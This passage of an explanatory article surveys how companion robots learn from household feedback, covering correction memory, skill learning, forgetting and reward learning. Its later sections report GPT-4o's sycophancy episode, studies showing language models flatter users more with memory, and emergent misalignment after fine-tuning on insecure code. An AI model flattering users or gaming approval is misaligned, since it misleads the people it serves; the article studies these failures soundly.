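Suppose somebody has just asked for quieter music because it is late, and that request has a similarity of 0.40 to the lesson. "Abandon ship, it's nine o'clock" then scores 0.84 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 1.08, and the variation scores 0.72 + 0.24 = 0.96. Before the film question, somebody had asked for popcorn, which has a similarity of only 0.10, so the question scores 0.76 + 0.06 = 0.82. A threshold of 0.90 would get all three right. But if the child asks about the captain just after the request for quieter music, the score is 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.00, and the lights go out by mistake.

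ARMAR-6's software retrieves a fixed number of the most similar episodes, 16 in the main experiments, with no threshold for similarity, so it always retrieves something, even if nothing in the memory is relevant. When the researchers reduced the number to four, the robot needed more corrections, probably because the software missed useful episodes. When they raised it to 64, in effect showing every episode, the collection eventually grew too long for GPT-3.5, the older of the two models they tested. GPT-4 could fit the whole collection but did slightly worse on most measures, and the researchers suspect that the irrelevant episodes were the cause.

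### Blocks, bowls and corrections

Bärmann and colleagues used a simulation to measure the benefit of learning. In it, a robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls while a person watched and could correct it after each attempt. The table shows the hardest tests, which used six kinds of instruction missing from the hand-written examples. They ran each kind ten times with new arrangements of objects, and the robot kept its memory from run to run.

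Researchers compared ARMAR-6's full software with a version that couldn't learn and with two earlier systems, HELPER and Code as Policies. HELPER saves episodes that went well, whereas ARMAR-6's software saves corrected versions of episodes that went badly. Code as Policies writes its whole program at once and doesn't learn.

| System | GPT-4, right first time | GPT-4, right in the end | GPT-3.5, right first time | GPT-3.5, right in the end |
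|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 85.0% | 93.3% | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Without learning | 78.3% | 91.7% | 43.3% | 66.7% |
| HELPER | 81.7% | 91.7% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Code as Policies | 35.0% | 53.3% | 15.0% | 16.7% |

With GPT-4 as the controller, learning made little difference to the robot's final success rate; 91.7% and 93.3% differ by only one run out of 60. Learning mostly reduced how often the person had to correct the robot, from an average of 0.55 corrections per successful run to 0.16. GPT-3.5 gained much more, with 16 more runs right at the first attempt and a drop in corrections from 1.29 to 0.28. But GPT-4 was always the editor, so GPT-3.5 used lessons that a stronger model had written.

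Both models are several generations old. A robot with a current one would probably make fewer of these mistakes, so people should have less to teach it about blocks and bowls. They would still have to teach it private phrases, such as what a family says at bedtime, even if the model were perfect.

One correction in the simulation came close to teaching the meaning of a word. GPT-3.5 at first interpreted "the corner" as a spot near the corner of the table. After the person said to put a block right into the corner without any margin, the robot also used the exact corner in later tasks.

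### What ARMAR-6 did with its lessons

The tests on the real robot were demonstrations, and the researchers gave no success rates. They focused on whether the robot understood what to do, and they avoided situations where its movements might fail.

ARMAR-6 learned the ladder lesson well. When asked to help clean the top of a dishwasher, it brought the sponge and the ladder, but for the kitchen counter it still brought only the sponge. It also brought the ladder when the user wanted to put cereal on the topmost shelf, but not when the user just said "the shelf". GPT-4 had asked on its own whether it should fetch the ladder, while GPT-3.5 had not, so a good model may need less teaching here than the demonstration suggests.

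The robot applied the juice lesson less consistently. It used both hands the next time someone asked for juice, and again when someone asked for something to drink at the table. But when the user asked for milk, it brought only the milk, and the user had to ask for a cup and correct it again.

The closest example to a household expression comes from the same demonstration. When the user asked ARMAR-6 to "serve" a drink, the robot followed an ordinary meaning of the word and handed the drink over. The user explained that "serve" meant putting the drink on the table, and ARMAR-6 did so from then on.

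The most worrying lesson was about speed. The user told the robot that the route from the table to the workbench was safe, so it could go faster there. The editor wrote a correct example, but the robot moved at its usual speed on the next trip. After the user complained loudly, the editor wrote another example with an explicit comment, and the robot sped up on that route. But it also sped up when going to the workbench from a different place, a route nobody had said was safe. This is the same kind of error as turning off the lights during the film, but it is more dangerous because the robot is a heavy machine in motion.

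The controller was also sensitive to wording. Adding "please" to a command sometimes changed what the robot did, more often with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4.

### From repeated requests to new skills

A robot that saves every lesson as an episode ends up with a long memory to search. *SkillComposer* (Woods and Seifi, 2026) shortens that memory by turning repeated sequences of actions into single commands. The system works in RCareWorld, a simulator for caregiving robots, and starts with five basic functions, such as moving to an object, grasping it and letting go.

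When a user types a request, one language model writes a program and another judges whether it would do what the user asked. A simple checker then makes sure that every function and argument is valid. If the program fails either test, the first model tries again, up to five attempts in all. The simulated robot runs the accepted program, and the system adds it to a collection. An algorithm called Stitch searches the collection for patterns that a single command could replace, making the collection shorter. Suppose ten programs contain the same four steps for handing something to a person, for a total of 40 steps. A new command reduces the total to 14, with four steps to define the command and ten to use it. Another language model gives the command a readable name, such as "hand_object_to_user".

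Woods and Seifi tested 20 requests in each of two simulated rooms, running each request five times. The hardest requests involved several steps and a person, such as feeding somebody a peach and then a banana. A model that only wrote the program succeeded in 2% of these. Adding just the judge raised this to 98%, while adding just the learned skills raised it to 4%. With both, the robot succeeded every time, and its programs used 5.5 commands, compared with 10.4 with the judge alone.

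So the judge made the robot reliable, while the skills mostly made its programs shorter. On requests about spatial relations, such as moving the rightmost banana to the left of a can, the full system scored 40%, compared with 76% for the system with only the judge. This difference may be due to chance, because the results varied so much between requests.

Twelve people with little or no programming experience then tried SkillComposer and a plain language model. For rearranging objects on a table, they needed an average of 1.9 requests with SkillComposer and 5.8 with the plain model, and their success rates were 92% and 50%. For feeding the simulated person, SkillComposer did slightly worse, at 67% against 75%, because people often had to make small adjustments at the end and its slower responses hindered them. Eleven of the twelve preferred SkillComposer, though their ratings of the two systems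 didn't differ significantly. The plain model had neither the judge nor the learned skills, so the study doesn't show how much the learning contributed.

SkillComposer adds a program to its collection once the judge and the checker have passed it, whether or not the user likes the result. A habit could therefore become a skill because the robot repeated it often, even though nobody in the family had asked the robot to keep it.

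### Changing what the robot takes into account

A correction often contains a reason. Somebody who says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" cares about the laptop, and presumably about the phone next to it. A robot that saves only the corrected path loses that reason. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that uses the correction to edit the list of things the robot considers when planning a movement.

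The robot gives every possible path a score and takes the best one:

*path score = weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + …*

A feature is something the robot can measure, such as its distance from the laptop, and a feature's weight is how much it matters. FLEX uses a language model to change the features in three steps. It first adds any missing features, in this case the distance from the laptop. It then generalises from the laptop to any electronic device. Finally, it removes features that don't matter, such as the distance from a wooden bowl. The robot learns the weights separately, from demonstrations.

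The researchers tested FLEX in seven simple navigation tasks, each needing a different combination of the three steps. On a scale where 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. In the task that needed all three steps, it scored 0.99, while a system that could only add features scored 0.69 and one that could only remove them scored 0.83. Letting the language model rewrite the whole list at once scored 0.78, so breaking the edit into steps seems to help.

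In another test, a simulated robot arm carried coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball past things it could damage. It received five corrections in a row, with different objects around it each time. FLEX did well after one or two corrections and continued to do so, while the other systems got worse as they collected irrelevant features. This matters for a robot that stays with a family for years, because even good corrections could fill its list with irrelevant features.

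Twelve people also typed corrections in their own words while watching the arm in simulation. They thought FLEX understood their intentions better than the two systems that could only add or only remove features. The researchers later combined these corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the right preferences. The researchers had chosen these preferences for the participants in advance, for instance that the coffee should stay away from electronics.

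FLEX also ignores how strongly somebody feels. It uses language only to change the features, so it can't use "Stay even further away from the laptop" to increase a weight. A more serious problem for a family robot is that FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which the researchers found works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones, including many of a family's own rules. If the robot has to keep coffee away from one shabby armchair because it was Grandfather's, FLEX might extend the rule to every chair, or to everything old.

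## How do ordinary people teach, and what do their reactions reward?

ARMAR-6 and FLEX mostly learned from corrections that researchers had planned or at least expected. A family's teaching will be less orderly. People give the same object two names, forget what they have already taught, praise a robot for something it hasn't done yet, and laugh when it gets things wrong. A robot that learns from them needs a method that can handle this.

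### Twenty-five objects in five sessions

In *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?*, Ayub, Mehta and colleagues (2023) invited 40 students to teach Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, over five sessions each. In each session, the student placed five household objects in front of the robot, entered a name for each one on a tablet and saved some pictures of it. The student then asked the robot to find objects on the table, including ones from earlier sessions if they liked, and the robot pointed to them. The experimenter stayed out of sight.

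Half of the students taught a robot that used plain fine-tuning. After each session, its neural network trained only on the new pictures. The other half taught a robot that used centroid-based concept learning (CBCL). In CBCL, a network already trained on a large collection of pictures turns each new picture into an embedding, as ARMAR-6's software does with sentences. For each object name, the software groups similar embeddings and stores the average of each group. To identify an object, it finds the stored averages closest to the new picture's embedding. Learning about a stapler adds new averages without changing those for the spoon.

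*A Human-Centered View of Continual Learning* (Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues, 2024) added 20 people and a third method. This method, the most complete form of rehearsal, kept every picture and retrained the network on all of them each time. The table shows how often each robot found the right object.

| Session | Plain fine-tuning | CBCL | Retraining on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 53% | 59% |
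| 2 | 29% | 54% | 61% |
| 3 | 22% | 54% | 48% |
| 4 | 24% | 53% | 46% |
| 5 | 26% | 55% | 51% |

Plain fine-tuning clearly shows catastrophic forgetting. But the other two methods found the right object only about half the time, and even in the first session, when there was nothing to forget, none of the three did better than 59%. So forgetting explains only some of the errors. Researchers had previously tested such methods on pictures they had carefully collected themselves, whereas these students showed the robot each object from any angle, under any name and as often as they liked.

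### The Better Robot

The first 40 students used 3 different names for the apple and 14 for the red cup, and no object had a name that everybody used. Ten students gave the same name to at least two objects, for instance calling a green cup, a red cup and a mug all "cup". Seven gave one object several names. One student named the glue "Insert Stick Joke Here", and another named the stapler "The Better Robot".

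Such names are close to what a household robot would have to learn, though a manufacturer might treat them as errors. In the larger study, one participant called the glue "Tom" and had forgotten this by the next session. When the participant asked the robot to find Tom, it pointed to the glue.

Students also differed in how hard they tried. Those who had programmed robots before saved about 6 pictures per object, compared with 4 for the others. With the forgetful robot, the experienced students increased this to more than 11 by the last session, while the others stayed at about 3. The extra effort made no significant difference to accuracy. Taking more pictures of the current objects can't help the robot remember earlier ones if its software never trains on those again, but nothing the robot did made this obvious.

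When the robot got one of the current session's objects wrong, 18 of the 40 students retaught the object at least once. Only 6 ever retaught one from an earlier session. So a manufacturer shouldn't count on owners to reteach old lessons, even when the robot has visibly forgotten them.

Ayub and colleagues also interviewed all 60 participants of the larger study. Unreliability was by far the most common worry, with 92 mentions spread about equally across the three methods. Participants mentioned forgetfulness 28 times, safety 25 times and the robot's bulk 19 times. Privacy came up only 7 times, perhaps because the robot was looking at a laboratory table rather than a private room. One participant noticed that the robot forgot things but couldn't tell whether the cause was "the robot or myself as a user". Many thought that such a robot could help older or disabled people, though 23 responses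 came from people who didn't want one themselves.

*Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues, 2023) analysed questionnaires from the same sessions. If the robot forgot what it had been taught, participants' trust in it fell over the sessions, as did their ratings of its competence and usability. However, they didn't find teaching it any more work. Their patience might not last in a home, since each of them taught the robot for only five sessions of less than half an hour.

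All of this happened in a laboratory with students. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study closer to real use, with people who care for older adults, either professionally or as family and friends. Over up to three visits to a house at Georgia Tech, the carers will use kinesthetic teaching to train a pair of robot arms, and will finally choose tasks of their own. The paper is a protocol and contains no results.

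### Knowing what to teach

People know where they keep their own cups, so they may not think to tell a robot. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to spare owners from having to think of such details themselves. Smart glasses share the wearer's view with a household robot. When the wearer picks up an object, the software predicts what the robot might later have to do with it, checks its records and asks about something that is missing. If somebody is drinking from a cup, it might ask what they usually drink from it. It stores the answer as a record linked to that cup and that person.

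Eighteen people tidied five objects in each of three rounds, in a laboratory furnished like a home. In one round, they had to decide for themselves what to tell the robot. In another, the robot asked its questions after they had finished, and in another it asked them during the tidying. After each round, participants rated several kinds of burden from 1 to 7:

| Burden | Person decides what to teach | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during the task |
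|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall how they had handled the object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |

The robot's questions clearly saved people from having to work out what to say. One participant only realised that the robot might need to know what a laptop was for when it asked. But the overall workload hardly changed, and there is only weak evidence that questions during the task were more disruptive. Eleven of the 18 participants liked being asked during the task best, and five preferred to answer afterwards, some of them because they could do so in comfort.

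A participant also complained that the robot confirmed it had remembered something without saying what: "What did you remember? I don't know what you remembered." This is a serious problem because the software has to convert spoken answers into records, and it could easily turn "I had tea in this today" into a rule about tea. Hu and colleagues recommend that a robot read back the exact fact it has stored, including qualifiers like "usually". They measured which kind of teaching people find bearable, but because they didn't check whether the records were correct, we can't tell which kind teaches the robot best.

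### Praise for something the robot hasn't done yet

Answering questions takes time, and it is easier to teach by reacting to what the robot does. In *reinforcement learning*, a machine tries actions and comes to favour those that bring a high *reward*. The reward is a number, such as the points scored in a game. For a companion robot, it could come from a button press, the words "good robot" or a smile.

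The standard method assumes that people give rewards to judge what the machine has just done. Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) tested this with a video game in which people used reward and punishment to teach a simulated robot. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2006) reports that people also used rewards to guide what the robot would do next, in effect encouraging it.

Suppose a robot is standing in front of a bowl and a spoon, and its owner wants it to pick up the bowl. It turns towards the bowl, and the owner says "Yes, good!" to urge it on. The software treats the praise as a reward for the last action, which was turning towards the bowl. With enough encouragement, the robot may learn to turn towards the bowl and stay there without picking it up.

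Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, report that people changed how they taught as they formed an idea of how the learner worked. So a person's "good" might mean something different in the second week of teaching than in the first.

One remedy is to let people give guidance separately from feedback. After their first experiment, Thomaz and Breazeal identified three changes to the learner: a channel for guidance, behaviour that shows what the learner is about to do, and a better response to mistakes. In a second experiment, a learner that could take guidance did significantly better on several measures. Training people to use rewards differently might also have worked, but changing the software is easier than training everyone who buys a robot.

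### How a reaction becomes a habit

TAMER, which Knox and Stone presented in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), is a simple system for learning from reactions. It works in four steps:

1. The machine does something, and a person signals approval or disapproval. The software records this as a score, such as +1 or −1.
2. The software assigns the score to the machine's most recent actions. People take a moment to react, so it spreads the credit over a short stretch of time.
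3. A model learns to predict what score the person would give to each action in each situation.
4. The machine takes the action with the highest predicted score.

Standard reinforcement learning methods add up the rewards that an action may bring later. TAMER uses only the person's immediate reaction to the action. Knox and Stone reasoned that people already think ahead when they judge an action, so the machine does not need to.

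A simplified rule for the third step is:

*new prediction = old prediction + learning rate × (score − old prediction)*

Suppose the robot whose family taught it to salute on entering "the bridge" predicts a score of 0.4 for waving at a visitor and 0.2 for saluting (the numbers are invented). It waves while a parent is on the phone, and the parent snaps at it, which counts as a score of −1. With a learning rate of 0.3, the prediction for waving falls to 0.4 + 0.3 × (−1 − 0.4) = −0.02. Saluting now has the higher prediction, so the robot salutes the next visitor, although nobody asked it to. The parent objected to the timing, but the robot lowered its prediction for waving at any time. A model that also took the phone call into account could learn not to wave during calls, provided it had seen enough examples with and without them.

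People also rate things inconsistently. One person may give a 4 out of 5 where another gives a 3, and the same person may be stricter after a bad day. Choosing the better of two things is often easier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which they preferred. About 900 such choices were enough to teach it a backflip, a movement that would be hard to define with a formula.

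The software has to turn these choices back into scores. It usually assumes that people tend to choose the better option but sometimes slip, especially when the two are close:

*chance of choosing A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))*

Here *e* is about 2.718. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. If B scores 0, the chance rises to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as likely as possible. A second round of training then shifts the robot's behaviour towards actions that score well. Developers of language models use the same approach, or shortcuts that skip the separate model of scores.

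### Fifty phrases and 250 raters

In *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback using LLMs*, Lee, Salim and colleagues (2026) used this kind of feedback to improve Pepper's gestures. The humanoid learned the rocket fist bump from recordings, but here a language model, GPT-4.1, wrote each gesture as a list of commands for single joints, with an angle, a speed and a pause. The gestures accompanied 50 fixed phrases, such as "Good job, keep it up!", with ten each for greeting, encouragement, apology, explanation and collaboration.

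The researchers filmed Pepper and put the videos online. In each of five rounds, 50 new people watched 20 videos each, for a total of 1,000 evaluations a round and 250 raters overall. They scored each gesture from 1 to 5 for expressiveness, relevance and fluidity, and could add a comment such as "arms barely moved".

After each round except the last, the model learned from the ratings in two ways. First, the researchers changed its weights by fine-tuning it on pairs of gestures with *direct preference optimisation*. This method makes the commands for the better-rated gesture more likely and those for the other less likely, without a separate scoring model. Second, they had a language model summarise the ratings and comments for each phrase. They added these summaries to the gesture model's input the next time it wrote a gesture, so the summaries worked like stored memory.

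By the fifth round, the ratings had risen significantly on all three scales for all five kinds of phrase. The relevance of the encouraging gestures rose from 2.00 to 2.78, one of the larger gains. Expressiveness improved less, and its largest gain was 0.32, for apologies. About half of the fifth-round evaluations were above 3, so the gestures went from poor to middling. Most of the early improvement came in the second round, and the ratings then slipped before recovering.

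Some of the model's changes were rather crude. After people complained about the arm movements in the first round, it almost stopped moving the arms. In the third round, it often just nodded. In the fourth, it added a suitable new gesture, bending the torso forward to apologize. But by the fifth, the gestures had become less varied because the model kept reusing old ones. When the researchers removed the stored summaries and left only the fine-tuned weights, the model used the same four or five gestures for everything.

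The method naturally produces this narrowing. A nod is rarely wrong, so it gets decent ratings with every phrase. Somebody living with Pepper would notice the repetition by the end of the first evening, but each rating covers a single phrase and doesn't penalise the robot for having nodded with the previous nine.

The videos have other limits. The raters were not in the room, so they couldn't say whether a gesture came too close, startled them or made them feel better after an apology. Each group saw only one round, so nobody compared the first gestures with the last. The phrases also stayed the same throughout, so the model was tested on phrases it had already received feedback on. The ratings were averaged across 250 strangers, so a family whose grandmother loves large, theatrical gestures would get an inoffensive nod instead.

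### Letting one person choose

To suit one person, a robot has to learn from that person's choices without needing so many that the person gives up. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called CMA-ES-IG. The robot shows three versions of a behaviour, the person ranks them, and the robot uses the ranking to choose the next three.

The software describes each behaviour with a few numbers, which a neural network has extracted from a large set of examples. Like FLEX, it scores each behaviour with a weighted sum of these numbers and estimates the person's weights. It treats a ranking of three behaviours as two choices, first the best of the three and then the better of the remaining two.

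In an example with invented numbers, a robot initially thinks its owner is equally likely to prefer gentle or brisk gestures. An owner who prefers gentle gestures would score the slow, medium and fast versions 2, 1 and 0, while one who prefers brisk gestures would score them 0, 1 and 2. The owner ranks slow first, then medium, then fast. The probability of this ranking is 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49 if the owner prefers gentle gestures and 0.09 × 0.27 = 0.02 if the owner prefers brisk ones. After this one ranking, the robot can be about 95% confident that its owner prefers gentle gestures.

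Choosing which three versions to show is harder. An older method, Infogain, picks the set of behaviours whose ranking would teach the robot the most. It tends to pick behaviours that the robot currently rates as equally good. Once the robot has a good estimate of the person's preferences, these are all mediocre, so the person sees no progress even though the estimate is improving. Another method, CMA-ES, picks behaviours close to the current favourites. They improve over time but look so alike that people struggle to rank them. CMA-ES-IG generates many candidates near the favourites, sorts them into three groups and shows the middle of each group, so the three are good but visibly different.

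Fourteen people tried all three methods. They taught a robot arm how to hand them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and taught Blossom, a small tabletop robot, how to look happy, sad or angry.

| Method | Robot seemed to adapt (0–8) | Easy to use (0–8) | Preference (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.18 | 5.50 | 1.48 |
| CMA-ES | 4.69 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
| Infogain | 4.48 | 5.13 | 0.63 |

People liked CMA-ES-IG best, but the differences in the first two columns are modest. The participants were all university students, and there were so few that the researchers pooled the results for both robots. The robots chose from 1,000 ready-made handovers and 1,500 gestures, so a manufacturer would have to supply such a collection before an owner could search it.

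In the simulations, Infogain learned the simulated person's preferences more accurately than CMA-ES-IG when a behaviour was described by only four or eight numbers, and CMA-ES-IG did better only with 16 or more. The real robots used four numbers for handovers and six for gestures, so Infogain, the method people liked least, may have learned their preferences most accurately. Dennler and colleagues couldn't check this, because nobody knows a real person's true weights. People can only reward what they notice, and this may be a mild example of that problem.

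### When people reward flattery

Approval is useful evidence of what is good for somebody, and often the only evidence a robot can get. But a person may approve of a robot that agrees with them when they are wrong, or that lets them skip their exercises. Training a robot on approval rewards this behavior in the same way as real help.

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. An update it finished releasing on April 25 made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It described what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

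The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

Another example with invented numbers shows how this can happen without anybody wanting flattery. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal but 0.4 on thumbs ratings, because it points out a flaw in the user's business plan. A flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest reply wins by 0.72 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.64, even though the replies and users' opinions of them are the same.

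OpenAI's usual checks didn't catch the problem. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the update. The users' approval was especially poor evidence because the update had trained the model to win it.

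In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with a model. After talking to a flattering model, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. A companion robot learning from those ratings would have learned to flatter people, even though flattery made them less willing to reconcile.

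A chatbot's memory of a user can make its flattery worse. OpenAI had seen this in some cases with ChatGPT, though it had no evidence that it happened broadly. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues tested this with two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Models generally became more agreeable when they had information about the user, though the effect varied between models. The largest increases came with a memory profile, a short summary of who the user was. Models also reflected users' own views back to them more often, but only when they could correctly guess those views from the conversations.

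That last result is awkward for companion robots, because a good memory is one of their main selling points. Remembering that somebody takes tea without sugar is harmless, but a robot that remembers their politics and grudges can use them to tell that person what they want to hear, even if its weights never change. These studies used text, though, and nobody seems to have measured whether a robot's body and voice would make the effect stronger.

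### Eight children and three talking toys

Children may well be the most eager teachers in a household. In two sessions in October 2025, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues watched eight children, aged 6 to 11, play with Grem, Grok and Gabbo, three soft toys from the company Curio that converse using a language model (*Toys that listen, talk, and play*, 2026).

The children began by getting to know the toys, asking their names, birthdays and favourite colours. When one toy said its favourite number was seven, the children squealed and one hugged it. One girl was disappointed that the toy Gabbo had no phone number, because she wanted it to be able to talk to them at any time.

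Then the mood changed, partly because the toys often didn't respond to what the children said. They stopped talking only when they heard "go to sleep", so "go to bed" did nothing. One boy said his toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". The children shook the toys, hit one on the head, called them ugly and dumb, and joked about throwing one into the ocean. A boy repeatedly said he wanted to kill Grok, which the toy misheard as "killing rocks". The toys kept replying cheerfully, often apologised and never objected. When a child said he was smarter than the toy, it agreed that he was really smart.

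The study didn't examine whether the toys learned from any of this, but we can work out what a robot would learn if it treated such reactions as rewards. The children asked one toy whether it had chocolate on its face. It replied that they were its favourite candy, they laughed at it, and it said it was glad to have made them smile. A robot that counts laughter as approval would have recorded a success. When another toy couldn't answer an impossible sum, the boy who had set it cheered, so a robot learning from his reaction would have been rewarded for failing. And if the maker measured satisfaction by minutes of conversation, it would wrongly count a child who spent five minutes trying to turn the toy off as satisfied.

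The children were testing what the toys could do, as children do with each other, rather than trying to corrupt them, as crowds have done with chatbots. But another child would have answered back or walked off. Dangol and colleagues worry that toys which accept every insult may teach children that insults have no consequences, and they suggest that toys should set limits. However, a toy that learned from children's reactions might quickly lose those limits, because children rarely respond well to being told off.

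The study involved eight children from a university design group, who played with one brand of toy while adults were present, so it can't show how common such behaviour is or whether it would fade after a month at home. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) notes that there is still little research on how children use these toys.

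## How far does one lesson spread into the rest of the robot's behaviour?

A family that has taught its robot a fist bump will want it to greet other friends the same way, but not mourners at a funeral. The lesson has spread too little if the robot bumps fists only with the daughter who taught it, in the hallway where she did so, and too far if it offers a fist to the mourners. The lesson can also damage a gesture the robot learned earlier, such as a handshake, so that it offers a half-closed hand to a visitor who holds out an open one.

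Robots in the earlier experiments made all three kinds of mistake. ARMAR-6 learned to bring a cup with the juice, but then brought milk without one. It also sped up on a route that nobody had called safe. When Fetch's software used plain fine-tuning, the robot found fewer and fewer of the objects that students had taught it.

The first problem is hard to fix without causing the second, because a few examples usually don't show exactly what the lesson is. Five fist bumps with the daughter in the hallway fit a rule about her, a rule about children and a rule about anybody who comes through the door. A sixth bump with her there wouldn't show which rule is right. A bump with an uncle in the garden would rule out the narrowest rule, and correcting the robot for offering one at the funeral would rule out the broadest. Somebody could also tell the robot what the gesture is for.

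### How new training overwrites an old gesture

An imaginary robot with only two weights can show how catastrophic forgetting happens. Its software sets how far the hand closes, from 0 for open to 1 for a fist. It uses the "arm weight" whenever somebody holds out an arm, and adds the "fist weight" if that person's hand is closed. A handshake therefore uses only the arm weight, while a fist bump uses both.

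After each example, training corrects every weight that the software counted:

*new weight = old weight + learning rate × (right answer − robot's answer)*

With a learning rate of 0.25, the robot forgets its handshake like this:

1. The robot has learned only handshakes. Both weights are 0, so it always opens its hand.
2. The family shows it a fist bump, for which the right answer is 1. The robot's answer is 0, so both weights rise to 0.25.
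3. At the next fist bump, the robot's answer is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and both weights rise to 0.375. With more practice they approach 0.5 each, and the robot makes a proper fist.
4. A visitor offers an open hand. Only the arm weight counts, and it is now 0.5, so the robot's hand stays half closed.

Nothing in the training discouraged this, because none of the new examples was a handshake. Rehearsal adds some old handshakes back into the training. When the software trains on one, the robot's output is 0.5 when it should be 0, so the arm weight falls to 0.375. The fist weight doesn't change, because nobody made a fist. The next fist bump produces an output of 0.875, and the correction raises both weights slightly. If the two gestures keep alternating, the arm weight gradually returns to 0 and the fist weight rises to 1, the only combination that is right for both gestures.

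A real network has millions or billions of weights, so some setting of them usually suits both the old gestures and the new one. Rehearsing old examples helps training find that setting, but somebody has to store the examples. Rehearsal also preserves lessons that the family would now like the robot to unlearn. If Grandfather has developed arthritis and no longer wants to shake hands, a robot that rehearses his old handshakes will keep offering him its hand.

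### The right action in the wrong room

A robot has to learn where an action is acceptable if it is to leave the mourners alone, and it has to keep learning as it enters new places. Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Context*, trained a neural network to judge where Pepper's actions are acceptable. They used synthetic pictures of the robot among people, pets and furniture, with 1,000 set in a home and 200 in each of five office spaces, including a hallway and a meeting room. Human raters had scored nine actions in these scenes, such as vacuuming, carrying drinks and starting a conversation, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).

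The same crowd may be a party in a living room or a meeting in an office, so the software makes two versions of each picture. One shows the room with boxes covering the people, plus ten decoy boxes to hide where the people were. The other shows only the people, against a blank background. Separate parts of the network process the two versions, and a final part combines the results into nine scores.

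The network learned the six places one after another, starting with the home. The researchers kept 60 pictures, or 5% of the training set, for rehearsal. At each new place, they mixed new pictures with an equal number of saved ones, drawn evenly from the earlier places. Afterwards they replaced some of the saved pictures with new ones so that each place had about the same share, roughly ten pictures by the end.

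The researchers measured forgetting as the average rise in error on places the network had already learned. It was 0.08 points without rehearsal and 0.02 with it, so rehearsing 60 pictures prevented about three-quarters of the forgetting. But even 0.08 is tiny on a scale from 1 to 5. Fetch forgot far more, probably because every session brought new objects with new names, whereas good manners are similar in small and large offices.

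The network's ordinary mistakes were a bigger problem than forgetting. Its typical error was 0.81 without rehearsal, 0.78 with it, and 0.76 when the network trained on all six places at once. Even with no forgetting, its scores would still be off by about three-quarters of a point, which could easily make a doubtful action look acceptable. Splitting the pictures helped only a little. With rehearsal, a network that used whole pictures had an error of 0.79.

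Karpinski and colleagues also tested three small models that process pictures and text on scoring the scenes, without training them for the task. The best had an error of 0.84, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.22 with the raters' scores, compared with 0.55 for the trained network (1 would be perfect agreement in pattern). A model can keep its error fairly low by giving every scene a middling score, but a robot couldn't use those scores to recognise when a scene, such as a funeral, calls for different behaviour. The largest of the three models had only about three billion weights, so these results are little evidence of what the best current models could do.

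The study didn't use a physical robot, and none of its six places was a chapel. The researchers averaged about three ratings for each picture. A robot trained this way would learn what strangers tend to find acceptable, but it would still have to learn how a particular family's habits differ, for example if they vacuum during parties.

### When a bad habit becomes a bad character

A robot that vacuums during a meeting is tactless, but a lesson that changed its character, meaning how it tends to treat people in all sorts of situations, would be more serious. The evidence on this comes from language models tested in text or in simulation. The results matter for companion robots that run on such models, but it is uncertain how closely a robot in a home would follow the same pattern.

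In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned several language models on programming answers that contained security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also behaved in toxic ways on subjects unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

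The training set consisted only of 6,000 requests for help with the programming language Python, each with a flawed answer. The test questions covered a broad range of subjects, including what the model would do as ruler of the world, how to make money quickly and what to suggest to somebody who feels bored.

Betley and colleagues also ran two comparisons. Models trained on secure code did not start behaving badly outside coding, and neither did models trained on insecure code when the examples presented it as educational. The second group also learned to write insecure code, but for people who had a good reason to want it. The broad change therefore seems to come from what the original examples imply about the assistant, which gives people harmful code without telling them.

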